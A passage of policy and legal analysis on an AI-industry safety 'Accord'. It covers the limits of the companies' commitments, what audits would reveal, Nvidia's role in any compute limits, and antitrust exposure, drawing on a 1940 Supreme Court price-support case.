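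These commitments cover how each company manages its own safety and don't require a developer to rent compute to a rival, keep renting it after a notice period, share data or delay a model. The auditors may discover a company breaking its own rules, but a rival that has slowed down would learn about it only if somebody published the findings. Nvidia's signature could matter more if the government decided to limit compute, because Nvidia sells most of the chips and knows who bought them.

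Signing the Accord with the president doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies pointed out that federal officials had known about the scheme and that it continued a policy the government had once encouraged, but the Court held that officials' tacit approval gave them no immunity. If the six companies used their meetings under the Accord to agree on a slower pace, the subscribers' lawyers could add that to their case.
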